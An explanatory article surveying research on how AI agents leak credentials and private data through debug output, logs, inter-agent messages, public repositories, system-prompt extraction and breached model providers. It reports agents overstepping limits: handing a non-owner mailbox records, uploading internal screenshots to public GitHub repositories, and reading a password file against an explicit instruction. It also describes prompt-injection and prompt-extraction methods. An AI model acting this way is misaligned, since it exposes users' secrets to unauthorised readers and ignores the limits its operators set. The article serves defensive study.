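# Why AI agents leak credentials and private data when asked for their logs or internal state

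## What an agent holds, and what counts as a leak

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads text, writes either an answer or an instruction to a tool such as a shell, an email account or a browser, reads what the tool returns, and repeats this until it has finished the task. To be useful, it needs access to private information such as passwords, access keys, messages and records of its earlier work. People also have good reasons to ask it about this information. A developer may want the record of a failed run, and a customer may want to know why a payment went wrong. Sometimes the agent reveals a password in its reply, either because it includes far more than the question needed or because it answers someone who had no right to ask.

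Security researchers have no settled name for this kind of leak, though "confession and log-dumping" is a fair description. The evidence comes from research on prompt extraction (getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions), agent privacy, prompt injection (planting instructions in text that a model will read) and credential phishing. On phishing, *CredLeakBench* (2026) found that agents often fail to tell whether a destination is allowed to receive a login.

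### One task from start to finish

Take an invented support agent at an online shop for bicycle parts. A customer writes in because the shop charged her twice.

The agent holds text before she types anything. The shop, as operator, has written a system prompt, the instructions at the start of everything the model reads. These instructions are to be polite, to refund up to 200 euros without asking anyone, and not to mention the dispute with the brake supplier. In her message, which comes next, she gives an order number and adds that she is in hospital and cannot get to her bank.

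The model cannot look up the order itself, so it writes a tool call, a line of structured text naming the tool and the order number, and the harness, the software around the model, runs it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) defines the harness as the layer that prepares the model's context, manages sessions and memory, executes tool calls, supplies credentials, applies approvals and feeds the results back. A credential is a string that gives access to a service, such as a password, an API key or a login token. Here the harness supplies the key for the order database, so the model never needs to see it. But the database returns the customer's whole record, with her address, her phone number, three years of orders and a note from a staff member who suspects her of abusing the returns policy. All of it enters the context window, which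 is all the text the model can read at a given step, whoever wrote it.

When the refund fails, the payment tool prints an error report meant for programmers. The report contains the full request, including the login token, and the harness passes it to the model like any other result. The token, which the harness had kept from the model, is now in the context window. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the flaws it reports in agent add-ons to debugging output like this.

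The refund goes through on the second try. The agent records the double charge in a memory file for later sessions. The harness stores the log, which is the record of the agent's messages, tool calls, tool results and, in some systems, its reasoning. The customer sees only a one-sentence message that her money is on its way, but the agent holds her medical situation, the staff note, the supplier dispute and a working payment token.

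Real harnesses accumulate much the same material. OpenClaw is an open-source harness that connects a model of the user's choice to chat apps, files and a shell. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes two weeks in February 2026 when twenty researchers tried to break a small group of OpenClaw agents. The harness inserted each agent's operating instructions, persona and user profile into the model's context on every turn, and the agents also had a long-term memory file, daily logs, email accounts and a shell. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* advises users to assume that anything in the program's own folder may contain secrets or private data. It adds that session transcripts can include pasted secrets, file contents and command output, and that any user or process with access to the disk can read them.

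An agent can reach secrets in its context window, which the model can copy into its output, and secrets in files or mailboxes that its tools can open. If an operator deletes a password from the system prompt, the agent can still retrieve any copy left in an email it can access.

### Log dumps and confessions

A log dump is a bulk output of logs, configuration, memory or context when a short answer would have been enough. *Security* (2025), by OpenClaw's developers, describes an early example. On the agent's first day, a friendly tester asked it to list everything in the home directory and share the result, and it posted the entire directory structure to a group chat. The listing contained only names, but folder names can reveal what a person is working on.

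Bulk also matters because a broad request can obtain sensitive data without naming it. Shapira and colleagues set up an agent running the model Kimi K2.5 to manage a fictional owner's mailbox, and planted a social security number, a bank account number and medical details in his ordinary correspondence. The agent refused when someone other than the owner asked for the social security number, but when the same person asked for the full email, the agent handed it over unredacted.

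A confession is an agent's account of what it did wrong. The word covers three situations that carry very different risks.

A developer can train a model to report its own rule-breaking to the people who supervise it. The main danger is that the report reaches anyone else or includes more than the supervisors need.

An agent may also admit a mistake, whether or not its user asks. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a configuration file during a routine code review. It collected all the computer's variables, leaked live passwords, and later admitted it. An admission like this is useful because someone then knows which passwords to change. But the agent leaks the passwords again if it quotes them in the admission and posts it where a whole team can read it.

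The riskiest case is when someone gets an agent to report on its activity and has no right to that information. One of the researchers in *Agents of Chaos*, who did not own the agent he was writing to, accused it of violating his privacy. The agent, also running Kimi K2.5, apologised. He then asked for a table of recent emails to fix the problem, and received 124 records with senders and subject lines, mostly unrelated to him. When he asked for more, the agent returned the contents of nine emails unrelated to him. The apology itself revealed little, and the damage came from the email records the agent then supplied to make up for the fault it had accepted.

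### Leaks that nobody asked for

In all the mailbox cases, a person asked for data and got it. Agents also leak data that no outsider has requested, as in the largest documented case of 2026. On 29 September, the security company Glow published *PixelLeak*, an investigation of screenshots that coding agents had put on GitHub, where most software teams store and review their code. Glow found more than 13,000 internal images from developers at over 300 organisations, in more than 900 public repositories.

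*AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) describes leaks that began when developers asked their agents to change a user interface and show reviewers how it looked before and after. GitHub accepts image uploads for code reviews only through the browser, but coding agents work from the command line, so some agents created a public repository and linked to the images there. At one manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, the images showed a utility company's billing records. In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's own username, where a security team that checks only the company's account would miss them. At a software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a reusable skill within a week and went on to upload over a thousand screenshots and recordings.

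Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code running Opus 5, on a private version of the game Minesweeper. The agent noted that GitHub would not display images from a private repository to reviewers, and concluded that it had to host them elsewhere. This solved the reviewers' problem, but the agent did not consider who else could open a public page in the reasoning that Glow published.

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a benchmark, covers such cases in a level with no attacker, where leaks come from misconfiguration, default settings or an over-helpful model. Stored files can also expose secrets without an attacker. The security firm Apiiro found secrets in Claude Code settings files and chat transcripts in public repositories, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026). Leaks with and without an attacker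 call for different defences. Teaching an agent to distrust strangers would have prevented none of the GitHub leaks, because the only person asking was the agent's own user. A block on creating public repositories would have stopped that workaround, but it would not stop an agent from disclosing the contents of a mailbox to anyone who writes to it.

### Who is asking

Suppose the bicycle shop's agent gets a request for the full log of the refund session. If the engineer who maintains the agent needs the log to find out why the payment tool failed, handing it over is ordinary maintenance. But if the engineer asks in a chat channel that outside contractors can read, the agent's answer reaches them too.

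The customer has a claim to part of the log, since much of it is about her, but none to the payment token. A stranger who has found the chat window has no claim to either. The agent may have trouble telling these people apart, because a displayed name is weak evidence of who someone is. Shapira and colleagues define the owner as the person who configures the agent and has administrative control over it, and a non-owner as anyone else who interacts with it. They warn against confusing a displayed identity with verified authority.

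The request can also come from a document, such as an incoming email or a web page with a sentence telling the agent to attach its log to the reply. This is indirect prompt injection, the placing of instructions in content that the agent reads while working for someone else. Any right to the log would belong to the document's writer, whom the agent cannot see.

Lastly, another agent may ask for information, or may just be present when it is shared. A courier company's agent needs the customer's address but not her payment details. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher told one agent to contact another and compare notes on their projects. The second agent mistook its own earlier messages for a twin's and began to post its source code publicly so that the two could compare.

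Contextual integrity is the view, from the philosophy of privacy, that a flow of information is proper if it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. A patient's diagnosis, for example, may pass from doctor to nurse but not from doctor to employer. El Yagoubi and colleagues turn this into something a program can check. For each task, they list the private fields and mark which ones the task requires in each channel, such as the final answer, a message to another agent, a shared memory or a log. An agent that schedules appointments may use the patient's name and preferences, but if the diagnosis appears in a channel where the task does not require it, they count a leak.

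A strict standard counts data as leaked once it enters a log, even if nobody has opened the log. It distinguishes internal exposure (the agent processes the data), effective leakage (the data crosses a trust boundary, for instance into a log) and real harm (an unauthorised party reads or exploits it). In ordinary usage, a leak means that protected data has reached an unauthorised reader, so a token in an unread log is still only an exposure. The strict standard suits an auditor who wants to catch problems early, but it gives higher figures, so leak rates from different studies are comparable only if the studies define a leak the same way.

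Some harnesses do not try to determine who is asking. OpenClaw's developers assume one trusted operator and state that the software is not a security boundary between hostile users who share an agent. They warn that in a shared workspace, any permitted sender could use the agent's tools to extract its sensitive files. Shapira and colleagues went against this advice when they ran their agents, and they set out to show that such failures can happen, without estimating how often. But a support agent takes messages from strangers, so its operator cannot assume a single trusted user.

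### The conditions for a leak

According to Matsuoka, data theft through an agent requires all five of these conditions: the agent has access to a secret, something triggers the disclosure, the agent has the authority to act, an egress is open (any route by which data can leave the agent's environment), and someone at the other end can receive the result. Matsuoka is describing hidden malicious behaviour that waits for a signal. A leak in response to an ordinary request needs only three conditions: the agent has access to the secret, the model writes it out, and the output reaches an unauthorised reader.

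*Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the private items a system selects for its internal work from those an attacker can recover from what the system shows. An agent can use a customer's address to choose a courier without ever printing it. It can also reveal the address indirectly, in the arguments of a tool call or in a paraphrase that a search for the exact string would miss.

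A small formula shows how the conditions combine. Let r be the chance that the secret is in reach, e the chance that the model writes it out on a given attempt, d the chance that the output, once written, gets to the unauthorised reader, and n the number of independent attempts. One attempt succeeds with chance ed, provided the secret is there to take. All n attempts fail with chance (1 − ed)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

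P = r(1 − (1 − ed)^n)

The r is outside the bracket because it describes the set-up rather than the attempt. If the agent cannot access the payment token, asking fifty times will not change that. The numbers below are invented and only show how the formula behaves.

| Case | r | e | d | n | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single attempt | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 4% |
| Fifty attempts | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 50 | about 74% |
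| Fifty attempts, model half as likely to write the secret | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 50 | about 57% |
| Fifty attempts, secret half as likely to be in reach | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 50 | about 37% |
| Fifty attempts, secret never in reach | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 50 | 0% |

A model that gives in to one request in ten, and whose output reaches the requester half the time, looks fairly safe on a single try but is not safe against someone who keeps trying. Training that halves e, the chance that the model gives in, reduces the risk from 74% to 57%. The benefit shrinks with more attempts, and at two hundred the risk is about 79% with the training and 80% without it. Halving r, the chance that the agent holds the secret, halves the risk regardless of the number of attempts. Closing the output route completely, so that d is zero, is as effective as removing the secret.

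Real attempts are not independent, and assuming they are can make the estimated risk too high or too low. A model that refuses one request will often refuse the next for the same reason. Suppose that half of all agents have an e of 0.2 and the other half have an e of 0. The average is still 0.1, but the chance of a leak after fifty attempts, across all agents, drops from 74% to about 40%. Repeated requests also tend to bring up the same material. Huang and colleagues note that a single query can reveal only what the system selected for it, so an attacker who wants more has to vary the questions to reduce the overlap. But a person who reads each refusal and adjusts the next request can raise e during the conversation, which a fixed value does not capture. Matsuoka cautions that success rates from separate experiments may not hold once the steps form a chain, so multiplying an e from one benchmark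 by a d from another does not give a forecast for any particular agent.

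## How secrets collect in an agent and by which routes they leave

The bicycle shop's payment token reached the context window because a refund failed and the payment tool printed an error report. Secrets can get there just as easily when everything works, such as when an agent reads a settings file or runs a script. They can then leave by several routes besides the agent's reply.

### How a debugging line exposes a key

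Many agents use skills, which are add-on packages for particular jobs. A skill combines written instructions, which the harness places in the context window, with scripts that do the work. Chen and colleagues describe a skill called google-workspace, which connects an agent to a user's Google account.

The script has to log in before it can do anything. Many harnesses run skills directly on the user's computer with all the agent's permissions, so a script can read keys from where programs usually keep them, such as configuration files and environment variables (named settings that the operating system passes to a program). This script gets two tokens from Google. The access token gives it access to the account for a limited time, and the refresh token lets it get a new access token when the old one expires.

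A line in the script then prints both tokens. Programmers add such lines to check that the login worked and forget to remove them before publishing the tool. This does little harm on the programmer's own machine, because nobody else sees the output.

But an agent's harness puts printed text in the context window with the rest of the tool's output, so the model now has both tokens, although it needed only the script's result. If the harness also logs the tool's output, the tokens remain in the log after the session ends.

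Anyone who later asks the agent what the tool printed may get the tokens back. The model can copy them from the context window or, in a new session, read them from the log if its tools can open it. Chen and colleagues confirmed the leak in a test where the request came from content the agent was processing. The attacker does not need to break any software. Deleting one line of the script would have prevented the leak, but a user who installs a skill to save time has little reason to read its code.

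### How often skills leak

To find out how common such flaws are, Chen and colleagues took a snapshot of SkillsMP, a large marketplace for skills, on 12 February 2026. They randomly selected 17,022 of its 170,226 skills, or 10%, for closer study.

The researchers first searched each skill's instructions and code for signs of credentials, then checked whether the code passed a credential to something that prints, saves or transmits it. This left 3,156 candidates. They ran each one in an isolated container with the coding agent Claude Code at its default settings, and supplied fake credentials in environment variables, configuration files and the skill's own login settings. Each fake credential carried a marker unique to that skill, so the researchers could trace a leak to its source.

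Each skill ran six times, three on an ordinary task based on what it advertised and three on outside content, such as a web page, that contained a hostile instruction to reveal the credential. A skill stayed under suspicion if it leaked in at least two of the ordinary runs or any of the hostile ones. Three reviewers then compared the behaviour of the remaining 1,427 skills with their documentation. They cleared 907, which sent credentials only where the documentation said they would and where the job required it. They found real problems in the other 520, about 3% of the sample, and attributed 437 to carelessness and judged 83 malicious.

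The careless skills contained 1,371 flaws, and 1,007 of them (73.5%) exposed information through printed output or similar channels. The paper's claim that debug logging dominates is based on this figure, which also includes responses from outside services, but the usual cause is a leftover print line like the one in google-workspace. Another 110 flaws involved passing a credential on the command line or in a web address, where other programs on the same machine can read it or a harness that logs its tool calls can record it.

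The paper also reports that 89.6% of leaked credentials are "immediately exploitable", which sounds stronger than what the experiment measured. The figure is the share of skills, 466 of 520, that exposed a credential while running in the sandbox. The other 54 had credentials written into their code, where anyone could read them, but did not leak them at runtime. The sandbox held only fake credentials, so the test shows that the skills disclose what they hold, but not how many real keys would still open an account.

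By the paper's own breakdown, only 283 of the 520 skills, a little over half, leaked consistently while doing their advertised job, though the paper suggests that all of them leaked in normal use. The other 237 leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs and were counted because they leaked when someone had planted instructions for them. But the search probably missed some flaws, because the code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and stopped tracking a key once a script had copied it into another variable.

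### Why deleted keys survive in copies

Some developers write the key directly into the skill, so anyone who downloads the skill also gets the key. Chen and colleagues found 249 such cases in the source code, documentation and configuration files of 107 skills.

Most developers fixed the problem once they knew about it, and the researchers count 91.6% of these cases as remediated. But skills spread through forks, which are copies of a code repository under other people's accounts. A fork does not pick up later deletions from the original, so keys that developers had removed from their own repositories remained in more than 50 forks. Since the original developer usually can't edit those copies, the only reliable remedy is to cancel the key at the service that issued it, which makes every copy useless.

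Malicious code survives in the same way. The researchers traced one attacker's code to 330 files in 70 repositories, under 15 skill names. When the marketplace's maintainers banned one publisher and searched for the skill by name, they found four remaining forks, but the code kept spreading under other names.

### Configuration files and instruction files

A coding agent starting on an unfamiliar project usually reads the project's configuration files to learn how to run it. Those files often hold database passwords and keys for outside services. The agent may need only the name of the database, but if it opens the whole file, the password enters the context window too. One coding assistant that was looking for a setting gathered every variable on the computer because one file was missing.

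Keys also get into instruction files, because a developer who wants an agent to use a paid service may write the key next to the instructions for using it. A harness like OpenClaw loads such files on every turn, so the key is available in every conversation, including those unrelated to the service.

AI coding tools may be making it more common for developers to write keys into skills. Chen and colleagues found references to assistants such as Copilot, Claude or ChatGPT in the change history of 72% of the skills that had keys written into them. They take this as a sign that the assistants spread insecure code. But they give no matching figure for skills without such keys, and it could be just as high if most skill developers now use an assistant.

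### A clean answer can hide a leak

Once a secret is in the context window, the agent's reply is the most obvious way out and the one developers are most likely to check. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe a healthcare system in which a scheduling agent sent a second agent a patient's complete medical record to prepare an appointment confirmation, although the confirmation itself contained nothing improper.

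Their benchmark, AgentLeak, tests how often this happens in 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. In a typical scenario, the agent has access to 29 private fields and needs three of them. The researchers ran each scenario with a single agent and again with two, a coordinator and a worker. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B, and both the full and mini versions of GPT-4o, and collected 4,979 valid pairs of runs between October 2025 and January 2026. All five models date from 2024, so the rates below may not hold for current ones.

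| Channel | Runs with a leak | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer, single agent | 43.2% | 4,979 runs |
| Final answer, two agents | 27.2% | 4,979 runs |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% | 4,979 runs |
| Memory shared by the two agents | 46.7% | 4,979 runs |
| Tool inputs | 62% to 86%, depending on the model | 100 scenarios per model |
| Logs | higher than tool inputs (85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 100 scenarios per model |

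Adding a second agent reduced leaks in the final answer, perhaps because the coordinating agent worked from a more structured description of the task. But it also let secrets leak through messages between the agents and through their shared memory, two routes that a single agent does not have. In 2,076 of the two-agent runs, or 41.7%, the final answer was clean but a message or the shared memory contained a leak. The paper describes this figure as the share of violations that a check of the final answer would miss, but it is the share of all two-agent runs. Since 68.9% of those runs leaked somewhere, such a check would have missed about 60% of the runs that had a leak.

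The gap was widest in healthcare, where 62.4% of runs leaked internally but not in the final answer, and narrowest in corporate work, at 24.6%. A model that rarely leaks to users can still leak often to other agents. GPT-4o leaked in 17.2% of its final answers and in 76.8% of its messages to the other agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rates for both, at 3.3% and 28.1%.

Logs contained private data more often than tool inputs did because they recorded the model's reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet put private data into tool inputs in 74% of the scenarios and into logs in 85%. In some runs the model considered a private detail and decided not to send it to the tool, but the log kept it. A later request for the log could therefore reveal information that the model had correctly withheld from the tool.

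Messages between agents leaked about as often without an attacker (69.3% of runs) as with a strong one (66.3%). These figures do not support the paper's explanation that attacks made its overall leak rate higher than the 28% to 35% found in a smaller test of four agent frameworks without attackers. The difference between the two tests remains unexplained.

In a separate set of scenarios without attackers, an output filter cut leaks in the visible answer from 48% to 1%, but the rate in the internal channels stayed at 31%. When the researchers also masked private fields in the messages and memory, in a trial of 120 scenarios, internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. The agents completed fewer tasks, 73.9% instead of 78.6%, mostly because some tasks required them to share data.

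AgentLeak applies the strict standard from the previous section, under which unnecessary sharing counts as a leak even if no outsider sees the data. It mainly covers personal and business information, which an agent can reveal without quoting it. Of 226 leaks classified by type, 184 were paraphrases, such as saying that a patient is being treated for diabetes instead of giving the diagnostic code. The researchers needed a second language model to detect these. Passwords are easier to search for, because a thief can usually use one only if every character is right.

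### Planted keys in real harnesses

In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) used their benchmark, SafeClawArena, to test whether agents leak secrets. Before each task, they planted fake credentials in the agent's files, with unique markers called canaries that would reveal a leak wherever they turned up. Afterwards, a program searched for the canaries in nine output channels, including the agent's reply, its outgoing messages, its memory files and the log of the gateway, the program at the centre of the harness.

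Earlier benchmarks mostly ran a model inside a simple test harness, which often had no lasting memory or log to leak from. SafeClawArena runs the actual software that people install and simulates only the Google services that software connects to. It tests three related harnesses in versions from early 2026. OpenClaw is the original, NemoClaw separates the gateway from the part that runs tools, and SeClaw adds a larger set of security measures. It runs each one with GPT-5.1-Codex, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all of which now have successors.

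The 406 tasks cover four kinds of attack. In 100 of them the agent uses a malicious skill, in 60 an attacker tampers with the agent's memory or settings, and in another 100 the agent reads a document with planted instructions. The remaining 146 tasks, which are closest to the subject here, test data flow. An honest user makes a request that looks legitimate, and the task tests whether credentials cross a boundary while the agent carries it out.

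Across all 406 tasks, attack success rates ranged from 20.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 on NemoClaw to 69.7% for GPT-5.4 on either OpenClaw or NemoClaw. The tasks were designed to cause failures, so these rates do not estimate how often an agent leaks in everyday use. The table gives only the data-flow results, with the average security score in brackets. The score is 1 if nothing leaked and 0 if everything did, and more dangerous credentials carry more weight.

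| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 60.3% (0.32) | 64.4% (0.31) | 30.1% (0.53) |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% (0.43) | 66.4% (0.44) | 14.4% (0.93) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.5% (0.35) | 45.9% (0.36) | 50.0% (0.30) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.2% (0.58) | 31.5% (0.58) | 41.1% (0.78) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.2% (0.67) | 4.8% (0.67) | 17.1% (0.94) |

Attack success rates alone make some combinations look safer than they were. Attacks against Claude Opus 4.6 running on OpenClaw succeeded only 8.2% of the time, but its average score was 0.67. If the other tasks had leaked nothing, the average would have been at least about 0.92. Many tasks must have leaked part of what the agent held without counting as successful attacks. Niu and colleagues note that data-flow leaks are often partial. An agent may reveal a database password but hide an API key, or keep both out of the chat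 while they remain in the gateway log.

In one of the ten data-flow categories, the user makes a harmless request, the agent opens its own gateway log to answer it, and the answer includes credentials from earlier tool calls. OpenClaw masks credentials in its console output, but Niu and colleagues list redaction and access control among the protections that such agents' log files lack. On SeClaw, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.03 in this category, which means that it leaked almost everything, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.91. The harness and tasks were the same, so the outcome depended almost entirely on what the model repeated from the log. An operator who relies on the model to withhold credentials may lose that protection by switching to a cheaper one.

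### Why a hardened harness does not help every model

SeClaw's extra security made attacks on the 146 data-flow tasks less successful than on OpenClaw for only two of the five models. The attack success rate fell from 67.8% to 14.4% for GPT-5.4 and by half for GPT-5.1-Codex. It rose for the other three, including Claude Opus 4.6, which failed 25 tasks on SeClaw and 12 on OpenClaw.

Niu and colleagues trace part of this to how the harness sends notifications. On OpenClaw, the model writes a message in ordinary prose and can include or omit a credential. SeClaw replaces this with a tool call that has a required field for the message body, and some models filled that field with the actual credential. The change helped GPT-5.4, which had been leaking credentials in its prose, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been leaving them out, began to leak them through the new field.

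But Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 got better average scores with SeClaw even though they leaked in more tasks, so they must have given away less, or less dangerous, material overall. Only Gemini 3 Flash did worse on both measures. A security team that cares about any exposed key would read these results differently from one that wants to limit the total damage.

NemoClaw's separation of the gateway from the tools did not measurably change data flow. Averaged over the five models, attacks succeeded 42.6% of the time on both NemoClaw and OpenClaw, compared with 30.5% on SeClaw. This is to be expected, because isolating two programs from each other does not help if the harness still passes the credential between them in a normal tool result.

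Some of SeClaw's measures had little effect even on the attacks they were meant to stop. Its memory checks lowered the success rate of the relevant attacks by one percentage point, and its screening of incoming text by six. Its clearest success came from not loading the plug-ins that come with some skills. A plug-in is code that runs inside the gateway, and a malicious one reads the credentials itself, so the model has no chance to refuse. Malicious plug-ins succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, whichever model was in use, and never on SeClaw, but SeClaw's users also lose any useful plug-ins that come with skills.

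Such limits are still necessary with a more capable model. In 20 tasks, the user asked the agent to run a helper script from a skill that looked legitimate but contained credential-stealing code. On NemoClaw, Claude Opus 4.6, the safest model overall, ran the malicious part in eight tasks where GPT-5.4 declined to. Niu and colleagues attribute this to Opus 4.6 being better than GPT-5.4 at following instructions.

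### The route to the company that runs the model

Secrets also leave through the agent's calls to its model. Most harnesses use a model over the internet and send it the context window at every step. If a debugging line prints an access token into that context, the token goes to the company that runs the model, and to any company in between, even if the agent never mentions it.

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports what can happen to a secret along that route. HD Moore is chief research officer at the security company Dragos and the creator of Metasploit, a widely used tool for testing computer defences. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Dragos team sent nearly two million prompts to popular AI services from July to November 2026. Each prompt contained unique web links and canary credentials, including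 working keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud service, AWS.

*Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) describes how a team traced about 2,000 routes from customer to model. Each secret appeared in only one request, so any use of it pointed to the route that had leaked it. Some routes were long, because a customer may send a prompt to a router, a service that forwards it to one of many companies with the right model, and that company may pass it on again. Every company along the way can read the whole prompt and reply. One router sent traffic to a marketplace it had not disclosed, and several hundred routes ran through a system the team could not identify.

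Attackers had broken into at least three of the companies that run models, the first in mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. The same company was also processing real customers' prompts, so Dragos concluded that the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

Some prompts reached other readers without a break-in. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), an article on the community news site anoni.net, describes a marketplace that sends each request to the cheapest seller. Sellers could read customers' prompts in their request logs. Some sellers, apparently individuals on home internet connections, tried to log in to test servers that Dragos had set up. In another case, a Chinese AI lab's systems extracted links from more than half of the prompts sent to its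 models.

Many of these prompts were sent with a request for zero data retention, a setting under which a company promises not to keep prompts and replies after answering. The lab extracted links from about two-thirds of the prompts that came with a request not to collect or keep data, and in two of the three breaches, some of the stolen requests had the zero-retention setting. Constantin reports that Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

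Companies have since confirmed parts of this. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter, a large router, announced on 22 November that it had dropped three providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 of the model services it offers, some only as a precaution. It said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. Two days later, the Chinese lab MiniMax said its security monitoring had been extracting links from some forwarded requests and automatically opening some of them. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件*, MiniMax switched this off on the routes it had identified and deleted the stored links. It reported no sign that prompts or replies had reached third parties, apart from the visits to the links.

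### What a stolen key is worth

In the largest breach, the attackers got a couple of hundred AWS keys and tested some of them within hours. They searched the accounts for more credentials and tried to add new users, which would have let them back in after the owner cancelled the stolen key. Constantin reports that the keys appeared in tens of thousands of calls to AWS in total.

Much of this was probably automatic. On 1 November the same attacker began using ARTEX, an AI system that looks for ways into computer networks. McDaniel, who works for a company that sells software to keep secrets out of prompts, argues that no person was involved in testing the stolen secrets. If so, trying a key takes almost no effort, and the thief has about as much reason to try one for an empty test account as one for a bank's servers. The owner of a leaked key cannot count on being too small to attract attention,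 and has a few hours at most to cancel it.

The study does not show how often agents disclose secrets, because Dragos itself wrote the secrets into the prompts. It also does not give the odds that a particular prompt will be stolen. The largest breach yielded a couple of hundred keys, roughly one for every ten thousand prompts, but during the worst periods at that company the attackers took everything.

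There could also have been more than three breaches. A canary key reveals a theft only when the thief tries the key, so Dragos would not have noticed someone who copied prompts without using the keys in them. Nor can a canary key show whether anyone has read private information that doesn't grant access to anything. If the bicycle shop's prompts had been among those stolen, the shop could have cancelled the payment token the same day, but nobody could have made the customer's hospital stay private again.

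## Why a model discloses its own state when asked

In the formula from the first section, e is the chance that a model writes out a secret it can reach. This chance is higher because a context window has no access control, developers train models to be helpful and open about their work, and a model usually cannot check who is asking. The evidence on access control is by far the strongest, because researchers have tested hundreds of models on it.

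### A context window has no locks

An operating system checks each attempt to open a file against a record of who may open it, but a context window has no such check. The bicycle shop's agent receives the payment token, the instruction not to mention the supplier dispute and the customer's question as one sequence of text. Labels mark which parts came from the operator, the user or a tool, but the model has to learn in training how much weight to give them.

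Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, describe these labels as conventions that aren't backed by any separation in the model's architecture. They cite earlier research in which models often gave an operator's instructions and a stranger's message the same priority. They also cite newer work suggesting that models judge where a text came from partly by how it sounds.

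An instruction to keep the token private therefore competes with a request for the token and cannot block it. Disclosing the token is also easy, since even small models can copy text from their context.

The blog post *Claude code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (April 2026) describes a developer using Claude through the code editor Cursor. His project's instruction file told the agent not to read the file that held his local passwords, but the agent read it anyway. This is one person's account and doesn't show how often this happens. If the operating system had denied the agent permission to open the file, the agent could not have read it even if the model ignored the instruction.

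### How researchers tell a real prompt from an invented one

The best-studied case is system-prompt extraction. In early reports from 2023, people posted what looked like the hidden instructions of Bing Chat and GitHub's Copilot Chat, but outsiders could not tell whether the text was real or fabricated by the models.

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, measured prompt extraction by planting prompts they already knew. They tested 11 models with prompts from three collections and sent up to 105 requests for each prompt. They counted a reconstruction as an exact match if it contained every sentence of the prompt word for word, and as an approximate match if it contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens (words or parts of words) in the right order.

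By the approximate measure, GPT-4 leaked 86% of the prompts and the largest Llama 2 model leaked 95%. Alpaca-7B leaked the least, at 68%. GPT-4 and Llama 2 use special markers to separate the system prompt from the user's message, but the markers did not prevent the leaks. Newer models have since replaced all 11, so these percentages don't describe current models.

A real attacker has no original prompt to compare with, so Zhang and colleagues looked for agreement between attempts. A model that makes up a prompt will probably make up a different one next time, while a model that copies its real prompt will keep producing the same text. They trained a small model to estimate from this agreement how much of the real prompt each attempt contained. For most of the models tested, more than 90% of the small model's confident guesses were correct.

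Agreement between a model's answers is weaker evidence when the answers are vague. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that picks from 28 kinds of approach and adapts to each target, and reports that it succeeded on all 41 commercial models tried in January 2026. Success meant that answers to repeated and differently framed requests had an average similarity of at least 0.7. Only one model, Grok, gave actual prompt text. Another 29% gave detailed rules, and 68% gave little more than a name and general principles such as being helpful and honest.

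A model could give that last kind of answer consistently without any hidden prompt, because it could have learned the description in training. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI, and six of them never named the right one under any approach. All 11 still passed the consistency test. The reported 100% therefore measures how consistent the answers were, not how accurate, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

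Zheng and colleagues have better evidence for systems whose real prompts are available. Their agent's version of Grok's prompt scored 0.89 for similarity in meaning to the text published by xAI, Grok's developer. Its version of the prompt for one of Claude Code's helper agents scored 0.94 against the text in the software package. Both extractions were clearly genuine, though mostly paraphrased. A paraphrase is enough for someone who wants to copy a product or learn its rules, but stealing a password requires the exact text.

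### Leaks from live applications

In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 200 public applications on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and Quora's Poe. They sent each application requests collected from open security communities and repeated every request ten times.

The researchers counted a leak if the application's developer confirmed it. Without confirmation, they counted one only if at least seven of the ten replies had consistent content and two reviewers agreed. By this standard, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked, or 89%. The rate ranged from 81% to 93.5% across the platforms.

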